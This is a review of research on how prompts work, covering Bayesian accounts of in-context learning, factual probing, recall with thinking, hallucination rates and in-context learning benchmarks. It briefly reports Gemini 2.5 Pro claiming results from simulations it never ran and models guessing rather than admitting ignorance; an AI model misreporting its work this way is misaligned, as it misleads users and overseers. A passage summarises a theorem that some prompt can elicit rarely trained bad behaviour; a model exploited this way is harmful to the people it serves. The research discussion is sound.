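*Why Is Prompting Hard?* (Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a sequence with 70 per cent heads, though the obvious choice, can be a poor prompt for a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. If training covered only two coins, one landing heads 20 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, the best prompt for the second coin consists entirely of heads.

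Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 coin by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. A typical sequence of seven heads and three tails therefore gives odds of about 340 to 1, while ten heads give about 276,000 to 1. Even after ten heads, the predictor gives another head a probability of only about 0.7, because no coin in its training favoured heads more strongly. If training had covered every bias equally, the same prompt would raise that probability to 11/12. Whether a prompt is good depends on which alternatives it has to rule out, so it can't be judged from the target alone.

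Expert demonstrations can be inefficient for the same reason. Wenliang and colleagues trained predictors on records of players with varying skill who chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. A prompt contained eight choices and their results, and the prompted predictor then played 300 rounds on new machines. The best prompts showed a player who explored very little and stuck to the machine that paid. Prompts showing the most skilled player in the training data led to lower winnings, and had to be four times as long to match the best prompts. Presumably an unskilled player seldom sticks to the better machine, so a prompt that shows a player doing so is strong evidence of skill.

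Wenliang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and Gemma 3 on film reviews, with prompts that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to induce praise or criticism. The prompt that most helped a model predict positive or negative reviews did not always express the same sentiment as the reviews. This resembles the coin results, but nobody knows the ideal predictor for film reviews, so the cause could be different.

### Bringing out what training made rare

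The example with seven tails shows how a short prompt can give most of the weight to a task that made up 1 per cent of training. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to unwanted behaviour that developers have tried to train out. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part with a small weight α. They prove that if α is above zero and the two parts produce sufficiently different text, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost like the badly behaved part.

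The prompt length that guarantees this grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only a fixed amount to the length. In the same framework, a system prompt that encourages good behaviour makes the required prompt longer, but such a prompt still exists.

The theorem does not cover behaviour that training has removed completely, or input and output filters outside the model. It also assumes that the mixture describes the model fairly. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two parts from a real model, so their experiments with Llama 2 used separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins. The results were consistent with the theory but don't establish that the model consists of such parts.

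The theorem also applies to desirable behaviour. If careful or impartial answers have a small but positive weight, and the text that goes with them is distinctive enough, some prompt should make them dominant. The theorem does not guarantee that simply asking for such answers will work.

Around the same time, Bhargava and colleagues tested how far prompts could control the next token in three models, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b, without assuming any particular task. They took 5,000 excerpts from Wikipedia and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before an excerpt, made a chosen token the most probable continuation. They succeeded over 97 per cent of the time when the target was the actual next word, and at least 85 per cent of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens that were most likely without the prompt. When they drew targets from the whole vocabulary, from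 the most to the least likely, they succeeded only 46 per cent of the time with Falcon-7b.

These figures are lower bounds, since the searches may have missed some prompts, and they cover single tokens from small, old models. On the Bayesian account, a less likely outcome should usually take more evidence. But among the tokens that Bhargava and colleagues could get the models to produce, the unlikely ones needed prompts about as short as the likely ones. Some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary took four prompt tokens or fewer. Such prompts may work by exploiting quirks of the network rather than by indicating a task.

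### How closely real models follow Bayes' rule

In small controlled experiments, trained transformers match the ideal predictor well. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) cites several studies that found this, but leaves large-scale tests on natural language to future work.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested how ordinary language models, most with up to 8 billion weights, predict coin flips. Every model favoured heads before seeing any flips. Stating in the prompt how often the coin landed heads had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 per cent. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially for coins that always or never landed heads. Showing the models actual flips had more effect. Three flips improved the predictions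 considerably, although even 100 did not make them match the coin's rate of heads exactly.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a roughly Bayesian way from a poor starting point. But they had to assume that older flips count for less, whereas Laplace's rule weights all flips equally. And if the training text usually describes coins accurately, an ideal predictor should learn more from being told a coin's bias than from seeing three flips.

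Larger models can err in the opposite direction from smaller ones. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compared the predictions of seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, against Laplace's rule over 100 coin flips. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5. The larger models distinguished the coins better but frequently overshot, predicting values closer to 0 or 1 than the rule gave. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that consistency improves with size and capability across five model families, but it measures consistency by the correlation between actual and correct updates, which can be high even if every update is twice as large as it should be.

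A further test needs no assumption about the prior. An ideal predictor's current probability must equal the average of its probabilities after the next observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. This is the martingale property. For example, Laplace's rule gives a probability of heads of 1/2 before the first flip, then 2/3 after a head or 1/3 after a tail, which average to 1/2. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes 2024 experiments in which Falck and colleagues found that language models violated this property on several simple tasks, and concluded that the models are not Bayesian in general.

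Thinking changes the results a great deal. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented families of proteins and gave models each family's prior probability, the exact rules linking families to measurements, and up to six experimental results. Without thinking, all five models ended up assigning the correct family a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian experimenter did. With thinking, recent models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal experimenter throughout. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as necessary but reported results from simulations it had not run. When it could run Python, it matched the ideal experimenter on this version.

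This success differs from what Genewein and colleagues' theory describes, where the network's next-token probabilities are themselves the result of Bayesian updating over training tasks. The models that Filbry and colleagues tested wrote out Bayes' rule and applied it, which suggests that their training covered solving probability problems. Such a model could probably also handle the two coins if the prompt described them, since the calculation takes only a few lines. The coin networks failed on the mixture because their training contained only flips.

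Soft prompts can also work on untrained transformers, which the theory does not cover because they have no training distribution to condition on. Genewein and colleagues tuned soft prompts for transformers with random weights. The prompts brought performance close to the optimum on coins of every bias and fairly close on the two-coin mixture, though it fell quickly after the 50 flips used for tuning. This agrees with Hsu and Lai's theorem about random transformers. The same method had very little effect on untrained LSTMs.

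### Wording and tasks outside the training data

Bayes' rule is undefined for a prompt that had zero probability in training, because the posterior weights become zero divided by zero. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, examine two versions of this problem. In one, training covered the task but never paired it with the user's wording. For example, a speaker of Indian English may write "revert" to mean "reply", while a model's training on computer code links the word with undoing a change.

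Worked examples can compensate for unfamiliar wording. Suppose the wording favours a wrong task by 1,000 to 1 and each example favours the right task by 3 to 1. Seven examples are enough, because 3⁷ is 2,187. If the wording had zero probability under the right task, Bayes' rule, applied strictly, would exclude that task however many examples followed. Tong and colleagues therefore assume that the network treats unfamiliar wording as finite evidence, which the training data alone cannot guarantee. They also show that the advantage of more examples can disappear if each example has its own unfamiliar label, because each label adds misleading evidence.

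In the other version, the task itself is new. No prompt can select it directly, but a plan may break it into steps that training did cover, such as extracting a number from each record, converting it and adding up the results. Each step starts from the output of the one before, so errors accumulate and one poorly covered step can spoil the result. Tong and colleagues take the plan as given and do not study whether a model can find it.

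This makes it harder to say which tasks are out of reach for a commercial model. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody explicitly knows the training distribution of such models, and that it is hard to say what would count as substantially new for them. Fine-tuning adds to the difficulty because it rewards preferred answers as well as accurate prediction. The reasoning can also become circular if the only evidence of whether training covered a task is whether any prompt works. Testing the account requires separate evidence of what the weights contain. Such evidence is easier to get for a single fact than for a whole task, because an experimenter can check whether the model completes a sentence like the one it was trained on before asking about the fact in other words.

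## Tests of whether prompts add knowledge or help recall it

Rewording a question sometimes gets a better answer even when the new wording contains no facts about the subject. When researchers began to measure how many facts a model's weights contain, they inferred from such improvements that the weights already held the answer and the new wording helped the model recall it. This inference fails for optimised prompts, which can carry information about the likely answers without stating any facts.

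### Prompts that carry likely answers

The LAMA benchmark, which Petroni and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests a model's recall of facts with sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". A model scores a point if it gives "Florence" the highest probability. The most widely used part covers 41 relations, such as birthplace, employer and continent, with up to 1,000 facts each. BERT, an early Google model that predicts missing words, got 31.1 per cent right with human-written sentences. Petroni and colleagues regarded this as a lower bound on the facts in BERT, since better sentences might bring out more.

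Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, raised the score to 48.6 per cent with OptiPrompt, a method that trains a soft prompt for each relation on up to 1,000 other facts about that relation. An earlier prompt optimiser, AutoPrompt, had reached 42.2 per cent by searching for five ordinary tokens. The training facts did not overlap with the test facts, so it seemed that the prompts could not contain the test answers. For example, training a prompt on the fact that Dante was born in Florence should not reveal where John Donne was born.

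Other facts can still help if the answers follow a pattern. The training facts came mostly from Wikidata, a public database, where the answer to 72 per cent of the continent questions was Antarctica. Always giving the most common answer for each relation scored 17.3 per cent on LAMA. A simple statistical method that also used the words in each name scored 24.6 per cent, partly by learning that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

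AutoPrompt's prompt for musical genre was "freaking genre orchestra fiction acid", and BERT completed it with "jazz" for more than 95 per cent of the musicians' names. This prompt scored 55.3 per cent, while the human-written prompt scored 0.8 per cent. Jazz was the correct answer to about 55 per cent of the genre questions, so the improvement required no knowledge of any musician. Even adding the word "a" to "has the position of" raised the share of questions BERT answered with "bishop" from 9.5 to 50.9 per cent. Bishop was the correct answer to 27.3 per cent of them.

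As a control, Zhong and colleagues replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, which left no facts to recall, and optimised new prompts for this network. AutoPrompt scored zero, but soft prompts scored 19.9 per cent on a slightly reduced test, compared with 50.8 per cent on the real BERT. Nearly all the correct answers were the most common answer for their relation. A soft prompt can produce such answers in a random network by pushing the output towards the same word whatever name comes before it, much as the attention formula for prefixes would suggest.

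Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would not give the share of facts that BERT encodes, because BERT may also encode some of the facts that a pattern predicts. Zhong and colleagues instead sorted the test into easy facts, which at least one of three models could predict from the training facts alone, and hard facts, which none of them could. The numbers are percentages of correct answers:

| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
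|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 percentage points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on the hard facts suggests that it brought out some knowledge, although a cleverer method might have predicted some of these facts too. Optimisation also made some answers worse. For example, with either kind of optimised prompt, BERT placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica. On capital cities, where no single answer dominates, the hand-written prompts did better than both.

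In *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of this research, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) considered it unclear whether optimised prompts improve recall or give the model new knowledge. They also noted that a reworded prompt may work better because it more closely resembles the training text, which would be recall. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from scores alone. They also need a separate test of whether the weights contain the fact, and prompts that nobody has tuned on similar facts.

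### Encoded facts and known facts

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each linking two things, such as a band and its bassist. They wrote ten questions about each fact with the help of a language model and put them to 13 Google and OpenAI models, with and without thinking. Each model answered every question eight times, which produced about 4.5 million answers.

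To test whether a model encodes a fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer, and had it continue the text. A second version of the test ended the same passage with a question. They kept thinking off so that the model could not work the answer out in writing. The score for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

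A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 in at least one of these two tests. It counts as known if g is above 0.5 on each of four short questions asked without the passage. Two are direct questions, about whichever thing the article mentions later, and two are reverse questions, about the thing it mentions earlier. In each direction, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other is more conversational. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

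Combining the two definitions gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the models. The two Gemma models have 27 billion and 1 billion weights.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
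| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98 per cent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 per cent. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26 per cent of the facts despite encoding them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34 per cent. With thinking, both models recalled more than half of these facts, and the share ranged from 40 to 65 per cent across all the models trained to think. Larger Gemma models encoded far more facts but also had more recall failures, because a model can only fail to recall facts it encodes.

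Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact needs one success to count as encoded but four to count as known. GPT-5 without thinking passed both direct questions for 83 per cent of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74 per cent, but all four for only about 65 per cent. The figures for direct recall therefore understate how often someone who asks a single question will get the right answer.

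### The same fact asked in different ways

Calderon and colleagues illustrate recall failure with the first concert of the band Oasis, at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. A model may answer "Where did Oasis play their first show?" but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Berglund and colleagues had documented such failures earlier and called them the reversal curse. One explanation was that training on "A is B" creates a link from A to B but not from B to A.

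A multiple-choice version of the reverse question would offer Oasis alongside three other bands. If the models stored the link in only one direction, reverse questions should be harder in this format too. But nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse multiple-choice questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models encode the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

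The conclusion is plausible, but a multiple-choice question also puts the correct answer in the prompt and lets the model rule out the other options. One item in the benchmark is about the band that bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and Friends Again is one of the four options. A model may need a much weaker association to pick the right name from a list than to produce it unaided.

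Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational wordings of questions that asked for a fact in the same direction, and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Both versions were clear and contained enough detail to identify the fact, so the result doesn't apply to vague questions. The averages could also match even if the model recalls some facts only with the formal wording and others only with the conversational one. Still, the result is very different from the effect of the word "a" on BERT, and it suggests that polishing a clear question will not do much for a current model's recall.

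The subject's popularity mattered far more. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3 per cent of those from the least visited.

### What the Wikipedia passage gives away

The passages in the encoding test are typically about 100 words long and contain much more than the short questions. The passage for Bobby Paterson describes Love and Money as a Scottish band formed in Glasgow in 1985, lists its singer, drummer and keyboardist, and stops after "along with bassist". The short direct question mentions only the band and the three former members of Friends Again.

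If a model completes the passage correctly, some prompt can elicit the answer without containing it. However, a person who wants to know the bassist's name is unlikely to have the article text that precedes it, and would already need to know a good deal about the subject to write a suitable prompt.

The model might also guess the name from clues in the passage. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14 per cent of the facts by their test, so a small model cannot guess most of the answers from the passages. A larger model may use clues better, in which case the 98 per cent figure for Gemini 3 Pro is somewhat too high. Running the same test on articles about events after a model's training ended would show by how much.

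Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers very probably train on it, and they acknowledge that other sources may give different results. Even the least visited pages in their sample are public encyclopaedia articles, so models probably encode a smaller share of the facts in sources such as the minutes of a small-town council.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, provides some evidence on more obscure facts. Its original version has 6,000 questions meant to be hard for non-specialists, such as which county contained the farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The most accurate models in the 2025 paper, Grok 4 and GPT-5, answered 39 per cent correctly. The firm had used leading models' answers to make sure the questions were hard enough, which tends to lower the scores. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was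 answering 79 per cent correctly on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

We cannot tell from these scores how many of the errors were recall failures, because the benchmark does not test whether a model has encoded the facts. Among models with public weights, larger ones were more accurate, as one would expect if the smaller ones lacked many of the facts. The claim that recall is the main obstacle is therefore still unproven for specialist knowledge.

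### How thinking helps recall

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking might help with a question like the one about Oasis, which has no steps to work through. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of eight is right by chance. It might let the model infer the answer, for example from knowing that Oasis came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Or it might produce text that brings the model closer to the context in which it learned the fact, helping it recall the answer.

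More variety could turn no correct answers out of eight into two, but it could not make a model answer correctly nearly every time. In the models whose training had included thinking, the number of questions with consistently correct answers rose, so variety cannot be the whole explanation. These models also recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they encoded but did not otherwise know, and less than 20 per cent of the facts they did not encode. This fits recall better than inference but does not exclude inference, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

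The results were worse for models that thought only because a prompt instructed them to. With this instruction, all the Gemma 3 models except the smallest got at least one correct answer on more questions but were consistently correct on fewer. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. Calderon and colleagues suggest that training, rather than the extra text alone, may make thinking useful for recall. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't confirm this.

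*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that thinking helps models recall single facts that were otherwise practically unreachable. But when a model invented facts while thinking, its final answer was more likely to be wrong. If it wrongly wrote that Oasis came from Liverpool, for instance, it would presumably become more likely to name a Liverpool club as its answer. Gekhman and colleagues improved accuracy by favouring runs whose intermediate statements contained no invented facts.

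Telling a model to think step by step can improve its recall of facts even if it already thinks by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four such models on two sets of general-knowledge questions, with and without this instruction. The models recalled facts better with it, although they do not need it for mathematics or programming. One likely reason is that their training rewarded thinking mostly on problems with steps to work through. Further training that rewarded correct recall also improved the results.

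### Answering as an expert

Common instructions such as "Answer as an expert in the history of pop music" contain no information about where Oasis first played. On the Bayesian account of prompting, they could still help by giving more weight to the kind of text that experts write, which is presumably more accurate than average. *Playing Pretend: Expert Personas Don't Improve Factual Accuracy* (2025), part of the Prompting Science Reports series, concludes that they do not help.

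Such a result would make sense for models that have gone through preference alignment, because that training already favours accurate answers and assigning the role of an expert may add little. If a model encodes a fact but cannot recall it, the prompt has to connect the question to the fact. A few details about the band's early years might do this, but a job title seldom does.

### Permission not to answer

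Users can also instruct a model to admit when it doesn't know something. This adds no knowledge, but it could replace wrong answers with honest refusals. The prompt in the original version of AA-Omniscience already contains such an instruction. It tells the model to be clear if it does not know the answer or needs more context, and adds that this is better than a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues then calculate what they call the hallucination rate:

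hallucination rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partly correct answers + refusals)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get fully right, so it measures how often a model guesses instead of declining. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at high effort had a rate of 81 per cent despite the instruction, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26 per cent. Of all the questions, GPT-5 got 39 per cent right and about 49 per cent wrong, while Haiku got only 16 per cent right but about 22 per cent wrong.

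Jackson and colleagues, following Kalai and colleagues, blame models' guessing on the way most benchmarks award points. If a correct answer earns one point and both wrong answers and refusals earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right is worth making. The main AA-Omniscience score instead deducts a point for a wrong answer, so a guess that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. A model rewarded under the usual scoring during training may keep guessing even when its prompt discourages it.

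Some newer models guess far less. On version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 4 per cent for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and its Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm prompts all models consistently, so the gap between 26 and 81 per cent in the 2025 results must come mainly from the models and their effort settings. Permission to decline was not enough to stop GPT-5, one of the two most accurate models in that test, from guessing. The figures do not show whether the instruction reduces guessing, because measuring its effect would require running each model with and without it.

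Results from Google's models suggest that training is the main cause. Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the original benchmark mainly through its accuracy, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* notes that hallucination rates remained high. The Gemini 4 models, which have new weights, had much lower rates, but they were tested on a revised set of questions.

A model does not need much knowledge to have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8 per cent, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A model can also decline too soon, since Calderon and colleagues found that leading models could recall 10 to 20 per cent of the facts only with thinking. Neither thinking nor better wording can help a model recall a private fact that was never in its training text, such as what a family decided over dinner last night, so the model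 should decline unless the prompt contains the fact.

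## Tests of teaching new facts and rules inside the prompt

A model can answer questions about last night's family dinner if someone describes the dinner in the prompt. People routinely supply information this way, from product manuals to the rules of a new board game. A long prompt has ample room for it, but models have trouble applying it correctly. Since early 2026, several benchmarks have measured how often they succeed.

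### Unfamiliar texts and strict grading

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University created CL-bench to test whether models can learn from a text they have never seen. It contains 500 such texts and 1,899 tasks about them, and about half of the tasks depend on the solution to an earlier one. The average input is 10,400 tokens long. Experts spent about 20 hours on each text and its tasks.

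To keep models from relying on memory, the experts invented some of the material, such as a fictional country's legal system with its own precedents. They altered other material, such as historical events or scientific definitions, and took the rest from specialised or very recent documents. Without the context, GPT-5.1 solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks.

Each task comes with a list of yes-or-no requirements, 16.6 on average. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement. One context is the manual for an invented drone delivery system. The user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusty wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that does not exist. The model should refuse and offer a safe alternative that uses only commands from the manual. Gemini 3 Pro refused, but its alternative left out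 the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not specify the drone or the destination. It met two of the four requirements, so it got no credit.

The ten models in the original test solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average, and GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7 per cent. Results varied widely by subject. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 per cent of the tasks that involved applying written laws and regulations, while most models solved fewer than 15 per cent of those that involved new mathematical systems. The hardest group was tasks that required finding a pattern in data or working within a simulated environment, of which the models solved 11.8 per cent on average.

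Published scores have risen only a little since then. In May 2026, GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting took the lead with 27.9 per cent, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI benchmarks. In September, *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reported scores for four Chinese models: 27.6 per cent for Tencent's Hy4-preview, 27.0 for Kimi K3, 23.9 for Qwen3.8 and 20.9 for GLM-5.2. These figures do not cover the strongest models of late 2026, so the best current model may score higher.

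### How much a low solve rate hides

A model can learn a great deal from a context and still fail most of the tasks that depend on it. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 at medium effort met 76 per cent of the requirements but solved only 22.6 per cent of the tasks. Solving a task means meeting all its requirements, so if the model had an independent 76 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would solve a task with 17 requirements about 1 per cent of the time (0.76¹⁷). The actual overall rate is much higher, partly because some tasks have few requirements and partly because a model that meets one requirement of a task tends to meet the others. Under the same assumption, the model would have to meet each requirement 96 per cent of the time to solve half of the 17-requirement tasks.

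Zhong and colleagues describe most of the failures as near misses. That is somewhat generous, because only 281 of the failed tasks, about a fifth, missed just one requirement.

Strict scoring also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly rejected 2 per cent of the requirements that an answer had met, a perfect answer to a task with 17 requirements would fail 29 per cent of the time. Dou and colleagues had people check the grading of 100 answers and found it more than 90 per cent accurate, which does not rule out errors of this size.

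The test without the context has the same weakness. One unknown fact is enough to fail a task, so a solve rate below 1 per cent does not mean that GPT-5.1 knew almost none of the facts. Comparing the share of individual requirements that a model meets with and without the text would be more informative. The AllSpark Team did this when they selected questions for training a model. They kept a question only if a model met at least 60 per cent of the requirements with the document, at most 30 per cent without it, and the gap was at least 40 points. They did not expect a score of zero without the document, because a model can meet requirements about format or tone without reading it. Some of the 76 per cent that GPT-5.1 achieved on CL-bench probably comes from requirements like these.

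### Rules that the question does not mention

Models might do badly on CL-bench because they cannot find the relevant passages in a long text. Zhong and colleagues tested this explanation by running GPT-5.1 with twelve published methods for making better use of long inputs. Some methods retrieve passages or reorganise the text, while others make the model criticise its draft or check it against a list it wrote. With these methods, GPT-5.1 solved between 19.0 and 23.3 per cent of the tasks, compared with 22.6 per cent when it received the whole text. All twelve results come from a sample of 300 tasks, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance, but a large improvement would have been visible.

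Zhong and colleagues then sorted the requirements by what they check. About 23 per cent concern the content of the answer. Another 55 per cent concern rules that the context sets for a valid answer, such as the order of steps or the exact wording of a label, and the rest were hard to classify. In one example, a manual requires the answer to include the flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" if an event number is missing from a log. A model that notices the gap but leaves out the flag still fails. Only 23 per cent of the rule requirements could be inferred from the user's question alone, though 96 per cent could be traced to something in the prompt.

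When Zhong and colleagues asked the model to list the rules of a context, the lists covered 94 per cent of these requirements. They then built a four-step method in which the model lists the rules, writes an answer, checks it against the list and repairs it. With this method, GPT-5.1's solve rate rose from 22.6 to 28.1 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1 to 22.3 per cent. Results fell below the starting level when the lists were mismatched, so the extra text and computation do not explain the gain. However, the prompts also contained sample lists from other tasks, written in the style of the benchmark's requirements, so part of the gain may come from showing the model what this kind of benchmark rewards.

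Even with a nearly complete list, GPT-5.1 failed most of the tasks, so a model can notice a rule and still fail to apply it correctly. Dou and colleagues' error analysis supports this. Among GPT-5.1's failures, 55 per cent involved ignoring part of the context and 62 per cent involved misusing it, with many involving both. The stronger models ignored less of the context than the weaker ones but misused it about as often. Extra thinking helped only slightly, raising the share of tasks GPT-5.1 solved from 21.2 per cent at low effort to 23.7 per cent at high effort.

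Models have similar problems with everyday material. In *Ask Before You Answer*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on CL-bench Life, a companion test with 405 tasks about material such as group chats and fitness logs. In one task, a user pastes in 50 chess games and mentions being uncomfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asks which moves would have been better, and all four models replied in chess notation. The models met 81 per cent of the requirements whose wording mostly appeared in the final request, but 67 per cent of the others. They solved between 9.9 per cent (GLM-5) and 19.0 per cent (Kimi K3) of the tasks.

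A general instruction helped considerably here. Qi and colleagues used one set of directions for all tasks, instructing the model, among other things, to read every relevant part (including later corrections), include every item that qualifies and keep to the user's format. With these directions, the solve rate of GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, rose from 12.1 to 17.0 per cent. It reached 18.8 per cent when the model first wrote out specific questions about the task. A further round of checking and repairing more than doubled the number of tokens but brought no reliable improvement.

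These directions may have worked better than the generic request in Yu and colleagues' mathematics test because they name specific things that models often leave out. They also suit this benchmark, which rewards complete answers, but they could make a simple reply needlessly long.

### Learning a language from a grammar book

Kalamang is a recently documented language of Indonesian Papua with very little written text, so models have had almost no chance to learn it in training. Tanzer and colleagues reported that a model could translate between Kalamang and English after reading a 500-page grammar book in its prompt. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) asked which part of the book made this possible. They separated the book's Kalamang-English example sentences and word pairs from its grammatical explanations and gave each part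 to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The table shows CHRF++ scores on 100 test sentences. CHRF++ measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's words and letter sequences match those of a reference translation. Glosses are notes that analyse a sentence piece by piece. For example, the gloss for *sor=at* identifies *sor* as "fish" and *at* as a marker of the object.

| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
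|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples and word pairs only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| A short selection of example sentences | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

For translation into English, the examples did as well as the whole book with less than a fifth of the text. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples and word pairs, but only 0.7 points higher than the sentences with glosses. Aycock and colleagues found no significant advantage from the explanations and recommend collecting more translated sentences for anyone who wants to translate languages like Kalamang.

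The explanations alone doubled the score for translation into Kalamang. Some of this gain may come from individual words that the explanations mention rather than from the grammar they describe. The book is a linguist's description rather than a textbook, so a model has to work out how to use each rule in a translation.

Explicit grammar helped more when it was compact and the task was about grammar. Aycock and colleagues asked the model to tell real Kalamang sentences from versions with the words in the wrong order. A prompt listing standard features of the language, such as its word order, did up to 3 points better than one with the example sentences and up to 8 points better than one with the whole grammar book.

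These results come from a small 2024 model, so they do not show that models in general cannot learn from explanations. On CL-bench, the better models sometimes solve tasks by applying rules that experts invented, including the syntax of new programming languages. But models often fail on that benchmark too, even with the rules in the prompt.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave models the same new information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked questions that required reversing a fact or drawing a simple conclusion from it. The models generally did better when the information was in the prompt. Fine-tuning also led to correct reversals in some cases when the fact was part of a larger structure of related knowledge.

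Putting a fact in the prompt has an advantage over fine-tuning on it. Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "The mayor of Varnholt is Ilse Tamm", and the user asks which town Ilse Tamm governs. Attention can match the name in the question to the name in the sentence, and the town is only a few tokens away. A model fine-tuned on the same sentence may be able to name Varnholt's mayor but not the town Ilse Tamm governs, a failure known as the reversal curse. Lampinen and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by having a model draw inferences from the facts in its prompt, then adding those inferences to the fine-tuning text.

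Fine-tuning worked better than prompting for translation into Kalamang, at least for small models. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,200 example sentences from the grammar book, and it scored 18.5 with nothing about Kalamang in the prompt. The instruction-tuned version scored only 7.3 with the same sentences in its prompt. For translation into English, the two approaches scored almost the same, at 23.0 and 22.9. A specialised translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same sentences, came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book in its prompt when translating into Kalamang.

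The two comparisons test different abilities. Answering a question about the mayor requires finding one sentence and drawing a conclusion, whereas writing in a new language requires combining many patterns at once. Fine-tuning can build such patterns into the weights over many passes through the examples. The 8-billion-weight Llama may also be poor at using long prompts, so a larger model could narrow the gap.

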